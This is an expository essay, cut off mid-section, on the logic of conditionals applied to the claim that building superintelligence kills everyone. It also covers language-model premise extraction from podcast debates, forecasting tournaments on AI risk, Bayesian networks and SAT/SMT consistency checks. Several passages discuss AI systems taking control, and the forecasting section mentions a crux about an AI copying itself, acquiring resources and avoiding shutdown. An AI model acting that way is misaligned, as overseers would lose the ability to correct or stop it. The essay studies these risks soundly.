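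According to Adams's thesis, named after Ernest Adams, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is assertable to the degree that everyone's death is probable given that someone builds it. *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams 1965) explains the idea with bets. A bet on "if p, then q" lapses if p turns out false. Before anyone had landed on the moon, a bet that the Chinese would plant rice paddies there if they landed first was very unlikely to lose, because they probably wouldn't land first. The bet was still foolish, because it was even less likely to win. Adams proposed that such a bet is justified when it is much more likely to win than to lose, however likely it is to lapse. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone dies, but the same comparison of chances applies.

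A conditional can pass the Ramsey test even if its antecedent doesn't cause its consequent. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, imagined a person who believed that the United States would certainly use nuclear weapons in Vietnam whatever China did. That person would agree that if China entered the war, the United States would use nuclear weapons. Someone who expects an asteroid to kill everyone soon should likewise agree that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Anyone arguing that AI would cause the deaths therefore has to include the cause in the consequent, as in "If anyone builds it, it kills everyone".

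### The nearest possible world

The Ramsey test is a way of deciding whether to believe a conditional. Robert Stalnaker explained what makes a conditional true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On his account, "If A, then B" is true if B is true in the nearest world where A is true, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world. If A is actually true, the nearest such world is the actual one. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, whether the book's title is true depends on what happens in the nearest world where somebody does. David Lewis allowed for several equally near worlds and, for conditionals with "would", required B to be true in all of them.

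What counts as near matters a good deal here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 100 straws, one of which you will pick at random. Ninety are 10 centimetres long, one is 11 and nine are 20. The conditional to assess is "If you pick a straw longer than 10 centimetres, it will be shorter than 15." Only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15, so the conditional should be 10 percent likely. But if you pick a 10-centimetre straw, the smallest change that makes it longer than 10 turns it into an 11-centimetre one. Stalnaker's account therefore seems to make the conditional 91 percent likely.

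The same could happen with superintelligence. The smallest change that adds superintelligence to a world without it might be a system that barely qualifies and is easy to switch off. A forecaster who considered only that case would ignore much more powerful systems, even if people were most likely to build those.

Requiring the consequent to be true in all the nearest worlds causes a different problem. The conditional "if you toss a coin ten times, at least one toss will land heads" is almost certain, but this version makes it false because all ten tosses land tails in an equally near world. Likewise, one equally near world where people survived by luck would make the book's title false, even if superintelligence killed everyone in a thousand others. Conditional probability is the better guide for uncertain forecasts.

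### "Dies" and "would die"

"If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" suggests a conspiracy. Philosophers call the first kind of conditional indicative and the second subjunctive or counterfactual.

There is a similar pair about AI. Suppose that inspectors prevent anyone from building superintelligence until a working alignment method is ready, as sentence (3) of the running example requires, and that we trust them completely. No such method exists today.

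- If anyone builds it, humanity survives. (The inspectors must have let them, so a method was ready.)
- If anyone were to build it today, everyone would die. (There is no method yet.)

Both conditionals can be true. In the first, we suppose we learn that somebody has built the AI, and we infer what must have happened before that. In the second, we keep today's knowledge of alignment fixed and change only whether somebody builds the AI.

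A forecaster who wants to know what to expect on learning that somebody has built superintelligence needs an indicative conditional. A policymaker deciding whether to dismiss the inspectors needs a counterfactual, because their good record doesn't show what would happen without them. Edgington (2008) lists rational decision and action among the subjects that philosophers use counterfactuals to explain. The policymaker can use a counterfactual without assuming that nobody will build superintelligence, because its "if" clause can be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, someone remarks that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, which is evidence that he did ingest it.

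We can't tell from grammar which kind of conditional the book's title is. Some philosophers group conditionals about the future with the "would" conditionals, since people move easily from one to the other. Suppose I warn you, "If you enter that building, you will get hurt", and the roof collapses while you hesitate outside. I can then say, "You would have got hurt". The qualifiers in the book's full claim help more, because they bring the two readings much closer together. The claim is about a superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques, and we can't infer from the existence of such a system that somebody first made a breakthrough in alignment.

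### When two conditionals contradict each other

Suppose an AI executive answers Yudkowsky and Soares with "If anyone builds it, humanity survives". If both sides mean the material conditional, their claims are consistent, though they sound contradictory, because both are true in the last two rows of the table, where nobody builds it. Together the claims imply that nobody will ever build it, since if anyone did, everyone would die and humanity would survive, which is impossible.

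Adams gives the example of two people discussing an election. One says that if Brown wins, Smith will retire, and the other says that if Brown wins, Smith will not retire. Anyone who overheard them would infer that one of the speakers had no good reason for what they said, not that Brown will lose.

On Adams's account, the probabilities of death and of survival, given that someone builds superintelligence, add up to 100 percent. If one is 95 percent, the other is 5 percent, so nobody can be confident of both conditionals. The exception is a person who is certain that nobody will build it. That person would have to divide by zero to calculate the conditional probabilities. Adams stipulated that both conditionals then count as justified, and he admitted that this was arbitrary.

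Stalnaker's account has a narrower exception, since both conditionals are true only if there is no possible world in which anybody builds superintelligence. If there is such a world, then in the nearest one either everyone dies or humanity survives, so only one of the conditionals is true. This holds even if we are certain that nobody will build it. On the version with several nearest worlds, the two conditionals still can't both be true if building it is possible, but both are false if everyone dies in some of those worlds and humanity survives in others.

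These differences matter most when the premises leave open whether anyone will build superintelligence, as they do in Grace's outline. If we add the premise that somebody will build it by 2035, the executive's claim and the book's title can't both be true on any of these accounts.

### What a sceptic denies

A material conditional is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. If the book's title is read this way, denying it means asserting that somebody will build superintelligence and humanity will survive. Sceptics don't usually intend such a bold forecast. Many of them doubt that anyone will build superintelligence at all, and on this reading they would contradict themselves by also rejecting the title.

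Adams's example of the same mistake is the inference from "It is not the case that if John passes history, he will graduate" to "John will pass history". He thought people ordinarily deny "if p, then q" by asserting "if p, then not q". Stalnaker's theory has the same result unless p is impossible. On this view, a sceptic who denies the book's title agrees with the executive.

That is still too strong for some sceptics. Kraus, for example, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved their thesis, but he also thinks it is too early for their critics to declare victory, and warns that "uncertainty cuts both ways". Egré and Politzer argue in *On the negation of indicative conditionals* that the basic denial of "if A, then C" is the weaker "if A, possibly not C", which people can use to convey either of the stronger denials when the context supports it. "If anyone builds it, humanity might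 survive" therefore expresses Kraus's position without overstating it.

### Three inferences that can fail

Three patterns of inference are valid for material conditionals but not on Adams's or Stalnaker's account. All of them are tempting in arguments about AI. In the following example, a forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures, with invented numbers:

- In 2 futures, researchers solve alignment by 2030. Somebody then builds superintelligence by 2035, and humanity survives.
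- In 38 futures, somebody builds it by 2035 without a solution, and everyone dies.
- In the other 60, nobody builds it by 2035, and humanity survives.

**Chaining** is the inference from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to "if A, then C". The forecaster can reason as follows:

1. If researchers solve alignment by 2030, somebody will build superintelligence by 2035. (2 futures out of 2)
2. If somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, everyone will die. (38 out of 40, or 95 percent)
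3. Therefore, if researchers solve alignment by 2030, everyone will die. (0 out of 2)

The premises are certain or nearly certain, yet the conclusion has no chance of being true. The second premise is probable only because, in most futures where people build superintelligence, they haven't solved alignment, and the first premise is about the rare futures where they have.

We repair the chain by carrying the earlier condition forward. The valid pattern is "if A, then B; if A and B, then C; so if A, then C". The second premise becomes "If researchers solve alignment by 2030 and somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, everyone will die", which is obviously false, so nobody would accept the argument. Carlsmith's premises follow the repaired pattern, since each is conditional on all the earlier ones. Grace's outline carries the earlier conditions forward with the word "such", which limits the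 last step to goal-directed superhuman systems with bad goals.

**Strengthening the antecedent** is the inference from "if A, then B" to "if A and C, then B". Stalnaker's counterexample is a match that would light if you struck it, but not if you soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. In the forecaster's futures, everyone will very probably die if somebody builds superintelligence by 2035. It doesn't follow that everyone will probably die if somebody builds it by 2035 after researchers have solved alignment.

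People on both sides can make this mistake. An optimist who has shown that humanity would probably survive superintelligence in general hasn't shown that it would survive one that a reckless government built in secret. Adams's account permits strengthening when the premise is certain. If everyone dies in every future where somebody builds superintelligence, then everyone dies in every future where somebody builds it carefully. But if everyone dies in almost every future where somebody builds it, the careful futures may be the exceptions, just as kiwis can't fly even though almost all birds can.

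**Contraposition** is the inference from "if A, then B" to "if not B, then not A". Someone can be confident in the first and still have good reason to doubt the second. The contrapositive of the book's title is "If humanity survives, nobody built it". Suppose a more pessimistic forecaster thinks that somebody builds superintelligence in 99 futures out of 100, and that everyone dies in 95 of those 99. She is about 96 percent confident that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. But humanity survives in only 5 of the 100 futures, and in 4 of those 5 somebody built it and things went well. She should therefore be only 20 percent confident that if humanity survives, nobody built it. If humanity does survive, she should think successful alignment or luck is a more likely explanation than a ban.

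Contraposition can fail this badly only if the consequent is very probable anyway, as her death is. Adams noted that people often say "even if" in such cases. For example, "The game will be played, even if it rains" doesn't imply that if the game isn't played, it won't have rained.

His work also provides a practical check, which is to suppose that the conclusion's antecedent is true and ask whether we would still believe all the premises. Whenever one of these inferences leads from probable premises to an improbable conditional, learning that the antecedent is true would make us withdraw one of the premises. For example, if we learned that researchers had solved alignment, we would no longer believe that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence.

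An argument whose conclusion is not a conditional needs no such check if the conditionals in its premises are simple, because Adams proved that we can safely treat those as material. The two-premise argument of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne is valid on both his account and Frege's. Treating conditionals as material is risky when the conclusion is itself a conditional, as the book's thesis is.

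### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

Modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A, then B" to B, is valid on all the accounts so far. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, challenged it with the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had read the polls had good reason to believe two things:

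- If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
- A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

In another of McGee's examples, Uncle Otto digs for gold and silver in his backyard with very little chance of finding either. This example has a close parallel in AI risk. Suppose only two things could save humanity, a solution to alignment and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Each happens in 2 futures out of 100, never both in the same future, and everyone dies in the other 96.

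- If researchers don't solve alignment, then if humanity survives, a ban will have saved it.
- Researchers won't solve alignment.
- Therefore, if humanity survives, a ban will have saved it.

The first premise is certain and the second is 98 percent likely. But the conclusion is only 50 percent likely, because a ban saves humanity in half of the futures where humanity survives. Someone who reasoned this way might put all their effort into a ban without good reason.

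The main reply is that McGee's example reveals a problem with belief, not with modus ponens. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* compares a slightly modified version of his election example with a puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 percent likely to lose. If high probability were enough for belief, we should believe that each ticket will lose and also that one will win, and these beliefs contradict each other. So we can't just believe whatever is probable enough and then reason from it as if it were settled.

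The numbers in the AI example support this reply. The inference fails only because the forecaster treated 98 percent as certainty. If she becomes certain that researchers won't solve alignment, she can rule out the 2 futures in which they solve it. A ban is then the only thing that can save humanity, and the conclusion is as certain as the premises.

Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, explain the election case differently. They argue that "a Republican" can mean either a particular Republican or any Republican, and that this ambiguity interferes with our judgment of the inference. The ambiguity is absent from Uncle Otto's case, so it can't explain every example of this kind.

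McGee saw no reason to doubt modus ponens for simple conditionals. All his examples have a second conditional inside the first, and he suggested translating "If A, then if B, then C" as "If A and B, then C". Under that translation, the inference about the ban is no longer a case of modus ponens. The argument that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out contains no conditional within a conditional, so McGee's examples don't count against it.

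### Lewis's triviality result

On Adams's thesis, the sceptic's confidence in the book's title should be 10 percent. We can't assume that she also thinks the title has a 10 percent chance of being true. In 1976 Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no account of truth can make the probability that a conditional is true always equal the conditional probability. Stalnaker had hoped for such an account.

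A simpler argument from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leads to the same result. Suppose some statement X is true or false in each possible future, and its probability always equals the probability of death given that someone builds superintelligence. There are two possibilities.

1. X is true whenever the material conditional is true. X is then true in every future where nobody builds superintelligence, so the sceptic must give it a probability of at least 90 percent. But her conditional probability is 10 percent.
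2. X is sometimes false when the material conditional is true. Now take a forecaster who has ruled out only the futures where somebody builds superintelligence and humanity survives. Her conditional probability of death is 100 percent. But she hasn't ruled out the futures where X is false, so she can't be 100 percent sure of X.

Either way, the two probabilities come apart for somebody.

Lewis, who restated his result in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, called such results trivial because one can escape them only by giving positive probability to at most two incompatible possibilities. A forecast about superintelligence normally has at least three: nobody builds it, somebody builds it and everyone dies, or somebody builds it and humanity survives.

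The result rules out a single statement whose probability matches the conditional probability for every possible forecaster. It does not refute Adams's thesis or show that conditionals are never true or false. Pruss proved in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality* that any one forecaster's probabilities can be extended to include a conditional whose probability does match the conditional probability. But a different forecaster might need a different conditional, and the two would then be assigning probabilities to different statements.

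This affects how we should word surveys. If a pollster asks how likely the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is to be true, the sceptic could answer 91 percent or 10 percent, depending on how she understands "if". The pollster can avoid this ambiguity by asking her to suppose that somebody builds superintelligence, and then asking how likely it is that everyone dies.

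## How premises are recovered from what people say and write

Authors rarely number their premises. Before we can test an argument for contradictions, someone has to turn the prose or speech into a list of statements, and a mistake in that list carries over into every later test.

### Unstated premises and charity

Take the argument "AI systems will soon be smarter than we are, so they will take control." It is invalid as it stands, because AI systems could become smarter than us without taking control. The speaker has left out a premise, and logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. There are several ways to fill the gap, including these two:

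- Whatever is smarter always takes control of whatever is less smart.
- If AI systems soon become smarter than we are, they will take control.

Either premise makes the argument valid. The first is easy to refute, since many politicians give orders to scientists who are smarter than they are. The second only restates the step from premise to conclusion, so it gives us no reason to accept that step. The speaker probably had something more specific in mind, such as that AI systems will want resources we control and will plan too well for us to stop them.

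An analyst who follows the principle of charity chooses, among the readings a text allows, the one that makes its author most reasonable. Someone who instead refutes the premise that smarter things always take control may be refuting something the speaker never believed, and has not answered the better version of the argument.

An uncharitable analyst can also create a contradiction that wasn't there. Suppose a researcher says that nobody can control a superintelligence, and also that more research on control would make us safer. The analyst adds a premise that seems obvious, that research on an impossible task makes nobody safer. If "nobody can" means "nobody ever will", the three statements are inconsistent. But the researcher made only the first two, and those are consistent, because the research might convince governments that control is impossible and that they should ban superintelligence.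 The analyst has shown only that the researcher has to reject the added premise.

It helps to label every premise the analyst supplied, so that if a contradiction turns up, we can delete those premises and see whether it remains. We should also check the original wording, in case the researcher meant only that nobody can control a superintelligence *today*.

Charitable reading has limits, though, because a reader who is generous enough can explain away any contradiction as loose wording, and then no text could fail a consistency test. If the researcher had written that control research will never achieve anything, and elsewhere had asked for money because that research was about to succeed, a reader could fairly report a contradiction.

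### Extracting premises with language models

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) extracted premises from almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, and together they contain far more speech than a human analyst could get through. The method is called PEEL, short for Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs (large language models).

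The models first condense what each guest said about AI's risks and effects into a summary. One from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic then independently list the guest's conclusions, the premises for each and the links between them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares the two lists with the summary and produces the final version.

PEEL sorts premises into five types. The last column gives the share of each type that speakers left unstated.

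| Type | What it claims | Example | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | 9% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 5% |
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AI systems | 32% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | Controlling superintelligence permanently amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 40% |
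| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Social polarisation and unequal education are serious harms | 43% |

Three operators connect the premises. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow leads from premises to what they imply, and a caret attaches a value judgment to a claim. For example, part of one guest's argument has this form:

(AI assistants will be as smart as the AI systems attacking us + they will block the attacks) + (countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs + breakthroughs spread quickly) ⇒ the risks are manageable

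To find unstated premises, Koçak and colleagues assume that each speaker intended a coherent argument, though not necessarily an honest one. This is a limited form of charity, since a coherent argument can still have implausible premises. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76 percent of which relied on at least one unstated premise.

That figure probably overstates how often speakers leave out an assumption. PEEL extracted an argument from the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that warnings of AI doom are self-contradictory. The argument has ten premises, six of them unstated. One of the six is that arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable speculation. This follows from two things Andreessen did say, that these arguments lack testable hypotheses and that claims without testable hypotheses are unfalsifiable speculation. Here the models spelled out an inference, and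 Andreessen's argument needs no extra assumption to reach it.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

PEEL can compare people who never debated each other. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run.

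LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive through a series of slightly smarter systems, so engineers can add safeguards as they go. He compares this with the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement. He also expects many organisations to have AI, so good systems can fight any that go rogue.

Yampolskiy argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. PEEL supplies the unstated premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy adds that engineers can never verify a program with complete certainty, least of all one that rewrites itself, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

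PEEL tests the two conclusions first, by asking whether the same speaker could hold both. If not, it looks for the premises responsible, which must make incompatible claims about the same proposition. Two statements about what is merely possible don't conflict under this rule. AI could cure cancer, for example, and it could also kill everyone. A conflict counts as a root if it would remain even after the speakers had settled all the others. PEEL found three roots here:

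| Type of conflict | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malevolent people |
| Causal | Good AI systems can fight rogue ones | Existential risks allow no second chance |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Existential risks allow no second chance |

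Taken literally, none of these pairs is a contradiction. AI systems could improve gradually and still end up rewriting themselves. Countermeasures could have followed every breakthrough in history, even though an existential catastrophe would allow no second chance. The positions conflict only if we attribute to LeCun the further premise that countermeasures against superintelligence will also come in time. This is fair, because he needs something like it for his conclusion. Yampolskiy disputes this added premise, and he can do so while accepting everything LeCun says about the past.

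PEEL found four more conflicts, including one over whether gradual improvement can make AI safe, and classified all four as consequences of the disagreement about gradual progress. That classification seems doubtful, because two engineers could agree that progress will be gradual and still disagree about whether anyone can keep software safe for a century.

Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right, or whether anyone's premises are true. They also excluded every pair of arguments from the same person, so they don't test whether a guest is consistent with himself. A root conflict means that two people can't both be right about something, but both could be wrong.

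### Where the two sides divide

The interviews contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues removed 40 pairs in which one person had drawn both conclusions. They used PEEL to compare the remaining 9,182 optimist–pessimist pairs and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of them. The figure was 37 percent for employment and 26 percent for AI's effect on human relationships, so an optimist and a pessimist can often both be right in those debates.

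If conflicts arose at random among the premises, each type's share of the root conflicts would match its share of the premises. In the existential-risk debate it did not:

| Premise type | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about values. Koçak and colleagues find this hopeful, because research can narrow causal disagreements and people can eventually check forecasts against what happens.

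The ranking depends on how we categorize premises. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* divided them into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, with no separate type for forecasts. If we count forecasts as factual claims, the combined type accounts for about 45 percent of the root conflicts, more than causal claims do.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by writing their own lists of premises from thirty of the summaries and then reviewing PEEL's lists for the same thirty. In the first round, in November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In the second, in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found any invented content.

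This is good evidence that PEEL extracts premises faithfully from the summaries. But models wrote the summaries, and the students did not review the later judgments about which premises conflict. For those judgments, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. In 86 percent of the pairs of conclusions about existential risk, all three models gave the same answer about whether the two conclusions conflict. The two models that worked independently identified exactly the same premises as conflicting only 60 percent of the time.

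Language models can also agree with each other and be wrong. In the employment debate, PEEL attributed to the economist Paul Krugman the unstated premise that robots will not take all our jobs. It then found a conflict with a forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that displacement will speed up after about five years. But robots could take many more jobs without taking all of them, and Lee expects work that requires dexterity or creativity to last longer. The language models that did the analysis seem to have introduced the contradiction.

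### Asking the people themselves

Researchers working only from a transcript cannot ask the speaker what they meant. The Forecasting Research Institute used a slower method, bringing together people who disagreed. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts were far more worried about extinction than superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

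Perhaps the participants hadn't engaged with the arguments for long enough. To find out, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to locate the source of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven experts worried about AI. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical worried expert put in 31.

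The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed this to the greater attention politicians and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4's release. Adversarial collaborations like this one often end without agreement. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

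Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Both groups also see around a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics therefore accept something close to the first premise of the two-premise argument, and most of their doubts concern the second. They differ from the worried group over how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

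The two groups also disagree about speed. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as very low human well-being.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with two people who both think an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. The first gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The second gives a 1 percent chance, which would rise to 3.37 percent if the event happened and fall to 0.41 percent if it didn't.

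If both people are thinking of the same event, the gap between them would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. With a 20 percent chance that it happens and an 80 percent chance that it doesn't, the expected gap is still 24 points. Both people can therefore learn a lot from a crux without moving closer together on average.

The study's best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

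The method's main advantage over PEEL is that people can correct a misreading of their own views, but it loses the structure of each argument. A crux identifies evidence that would change a forecast, but not which premise the evidence supports or how that premise leads to the conclusion. The medians can't replace a premise set either, because each one can come from a different person, so together they may not match any one person's view.

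Fixed definitions also exclude some outcomes. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power would not qualify, though Carlsmith treats that as a catastrophe.

### Arguments as networks of probabilities

A Bayesian network represents an argument as a diagram. Each claim is a node, and arrows run from a claim to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

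P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × P(X₂ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The standard example has three nodes, for rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, and the sprinkler runs on 10 percent of rainy days and 40 percent of dry ones. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should lower their estimate of the chance of rain to about 6 percent, because the sprinkler runs mostly on dry days. But someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about the weather, so their estimate should stay at 20 percent. What we should expect if somebody builds superintelligence differs in the same way from what would happen if we allowed them to build it, and a network can represent both.

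The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built a network of this kind by hand and included Carlsmith's argument in it. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating the project's work, Meyer recommends drawing an argument map first and adding the probabilities afterwards. The map records the claims, how they support each other, the unstated assumptions and the author's expressions of doubt.

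Premises can change when an argument is turned into a network. Meyer summarizes Carlsmith's argument and attributes the summary to MTAIR's model. The summary begins with the development of transformative AI "this century", whereas Carlsmith's first premise has a deadline of 2070. Someone who expects such systems in 2090 would reject Carlsmith's premise and accept the summary's. The summary also omits Carlsmith's claims that there will be strong incentives to build the systems and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. It gives a total risk of 5 percent, but its six probabilities multiply to about 6.4 percent.

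A network also hides contradictions. Suppose an author writes that there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2040, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives and none if it doesn't, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe overall. The first three figures imply an overall chance of 20 percent. Those three fill the network's probability tables, so the 10 percent is left out. The finished network is coherent and doesn't show that the author's figures conflict.

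A network that records only probabilities also loses the strength of the evidence behind them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert with strong evidence on both sides and an expert with none on either might both answer 50 percent, and the network would not show the difference. Meyer notes that a network can include uncertainty about its own probabilities, but most authors never state this uncertainty, so the analyst has to invent more numbers.

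The arrows can't form a loop either. Meyer himself describes AI policy as full of feedback: a technical standard changes what researchers work on, which changes how AI develops and how companies compete. To represent a process that affects its own causes, the analyst has to split it into stages, such as competition in 2027 and competition in 2030. If an author wrote only that racing makes companies careless and that carelessness intensifies the race, the analyst has to add premises about timing that the author never stated.

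## How to test a premise set for contradictions

Once we have written out an argument's premises, we can test them for contradictions in four steps.

1. Choose a symbol for each thing the premises are about, and write down exactly what it stands for.
2. Translate every premise into those symbols.
3. Look for an assignment, meaning a choice of values for the symbols, that makes all the premises true. If there is one, the premise set is consistent.
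4. If there is none, take premises away until only a minimal inconsistent set remains. The premises in such a set cannot all be true, but the set becomes consistent when we remove any one of them.

A computer can do the last two steps. The first two require judgment, and a mistake there can spoil the result.

### Truth tables and SAT solvers

The running example is small enough to test by hand. Let B stand for "somebody builds superintelligence by 2035" and M for "a working alignment method is ready by 2035". The three premises become:

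- (1) B
- (2) not M
- (3) if B, then M

The translation of (3) follows from the original sentence. If nobody builds superintelligence before a method is ready, then anyone who builds it by 2035 has a method by then. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the symbols, here with "if" as a material conditional:

| B | M | (1) B | (2) not M | (3) if B, then M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
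| True | True | True | False | True |
| True | False | True | True | False |
| False | True | False | False | True |
| False | False | False | True | True |

No row makes all three premises true, so they are inconsistent. But (1) and (3) are both true in the first row, (1) and (2) in the second, and (2) and (3) in the fourth, so any two premises are consistent with each other. The three are therefore a minimal inconsistent set.

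The translation weakened the second premise. The original rules out an alignment method before 2041, while "not M" rules one out only until 2035. The contradiction still applies to the original premises, because each translated premise follows from its original, so if the translations can't all be true, neither can the originals. But if the weaker translations had been consistent, the originals might still have contradicted each other.

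Each new symbol doubles the number of rows, and a table for 30 symbols has more than a billion. A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that checks for consistency without writing out the table. It gives a symbol a value, works out which other values follow, and continues until it has satisfied every premise or reached a conflict. After a conflict, it goes back and changes one of its choices. In the running example, it has no choices to make. Premise (1) forces B to be true, (3) then forces M to be true, and (2) forces M to be false, so the set is inconsistent.

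### Solvers that handle dates

Premises about AI often contain dates and durations, which are awkward to express as plain true-or-false statements. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT solver, combines the search of a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic. Let b be the year in which somebody builds superintelligence and a the year in which the alignment method is ready:

- (1) b ≤ 2035
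- (2) a ≥ 2041
- (3) b ≥ a

From (2) and (3) it follows that b is at least 2041, which contradicts (1). Each pair is still consistent:

| Premises | Years that make both true | Why the remaining premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| (1) and (2) | b = 2035, a = 2041 | Somebody builds superintelligence six years before the method is ready |
| (1) and (3) | b = 2035, a = 2034 | The method is ready before 2041 |
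| (2) and (3) | b = 2043, a = 2041 | Nobody builds superintelligence by 2035 |

The dates also show how large the conflict is. The three premises would be consistent if (1) allowed six more years for building, if (2) allowed alignment to be ready six years earlier, or if each allowed three years' leeway. Someone who is unsure of both estimates by several years has less reason to be troubled by the contradiction than someone confident of both.

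### Finding the premises responsible

With a longer list, we also have to find out which premises conflict. Suppose we add two more to the running example:

- (4) The bridge premise is true: catastrophe follows if superintelligence comes before the alignment method.
- (5) Building superintelligence takes at least twelve more years, so b ≥ 2038.

To shrink this set, we remove one premise and test the rest. If the rest are still inconsistent, we leave that premise out for good. If they are consistent, we put it back. We do this for each premise in turn.

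If we remove (1) first, we have to put it back, because the other four premises are all true when b is 2043 and a is 2041. We can then remove (2), (3) and (4) in turn without ending the contradiction, which leaves (1) and (5). These two give incompatible dates for building superintelligence. If we remove (5) first, the other premises still contradict each other, so we can leave it out, and we end up with (1), (2) and (3).

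The list therefore contains two separate conflicts, and an analyst who stopped after finding one would miss the other. Giving up (2) or (3) would resolve only one conflict. Giving up (1) would resolve both, but this doesn't prove (1) is false, since (2) and (5) might both be mistaken instead.

Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues built a tool that looks for contradictions in very large collections of axioms, the basic assumptions of a formal theory. It selects groups of axioms that share certain symbols and gives each group to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The tool found contradictions in several large collections, and the small inconsistent sets it extracted helped identify the axioms probably at fault.

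### Testing premises that begin with "if"

Suppose a cautious author replaces the first premise with "If anyone ever builds superintelligence, somebody builds it by 2035". To translate this, we need a symbol S for "somebody builds superintelligence at some time". The third premise becomes conditional too, because it is also true if nobody ever builds superintelligence:

- (1) if S, then b ≤ 2035
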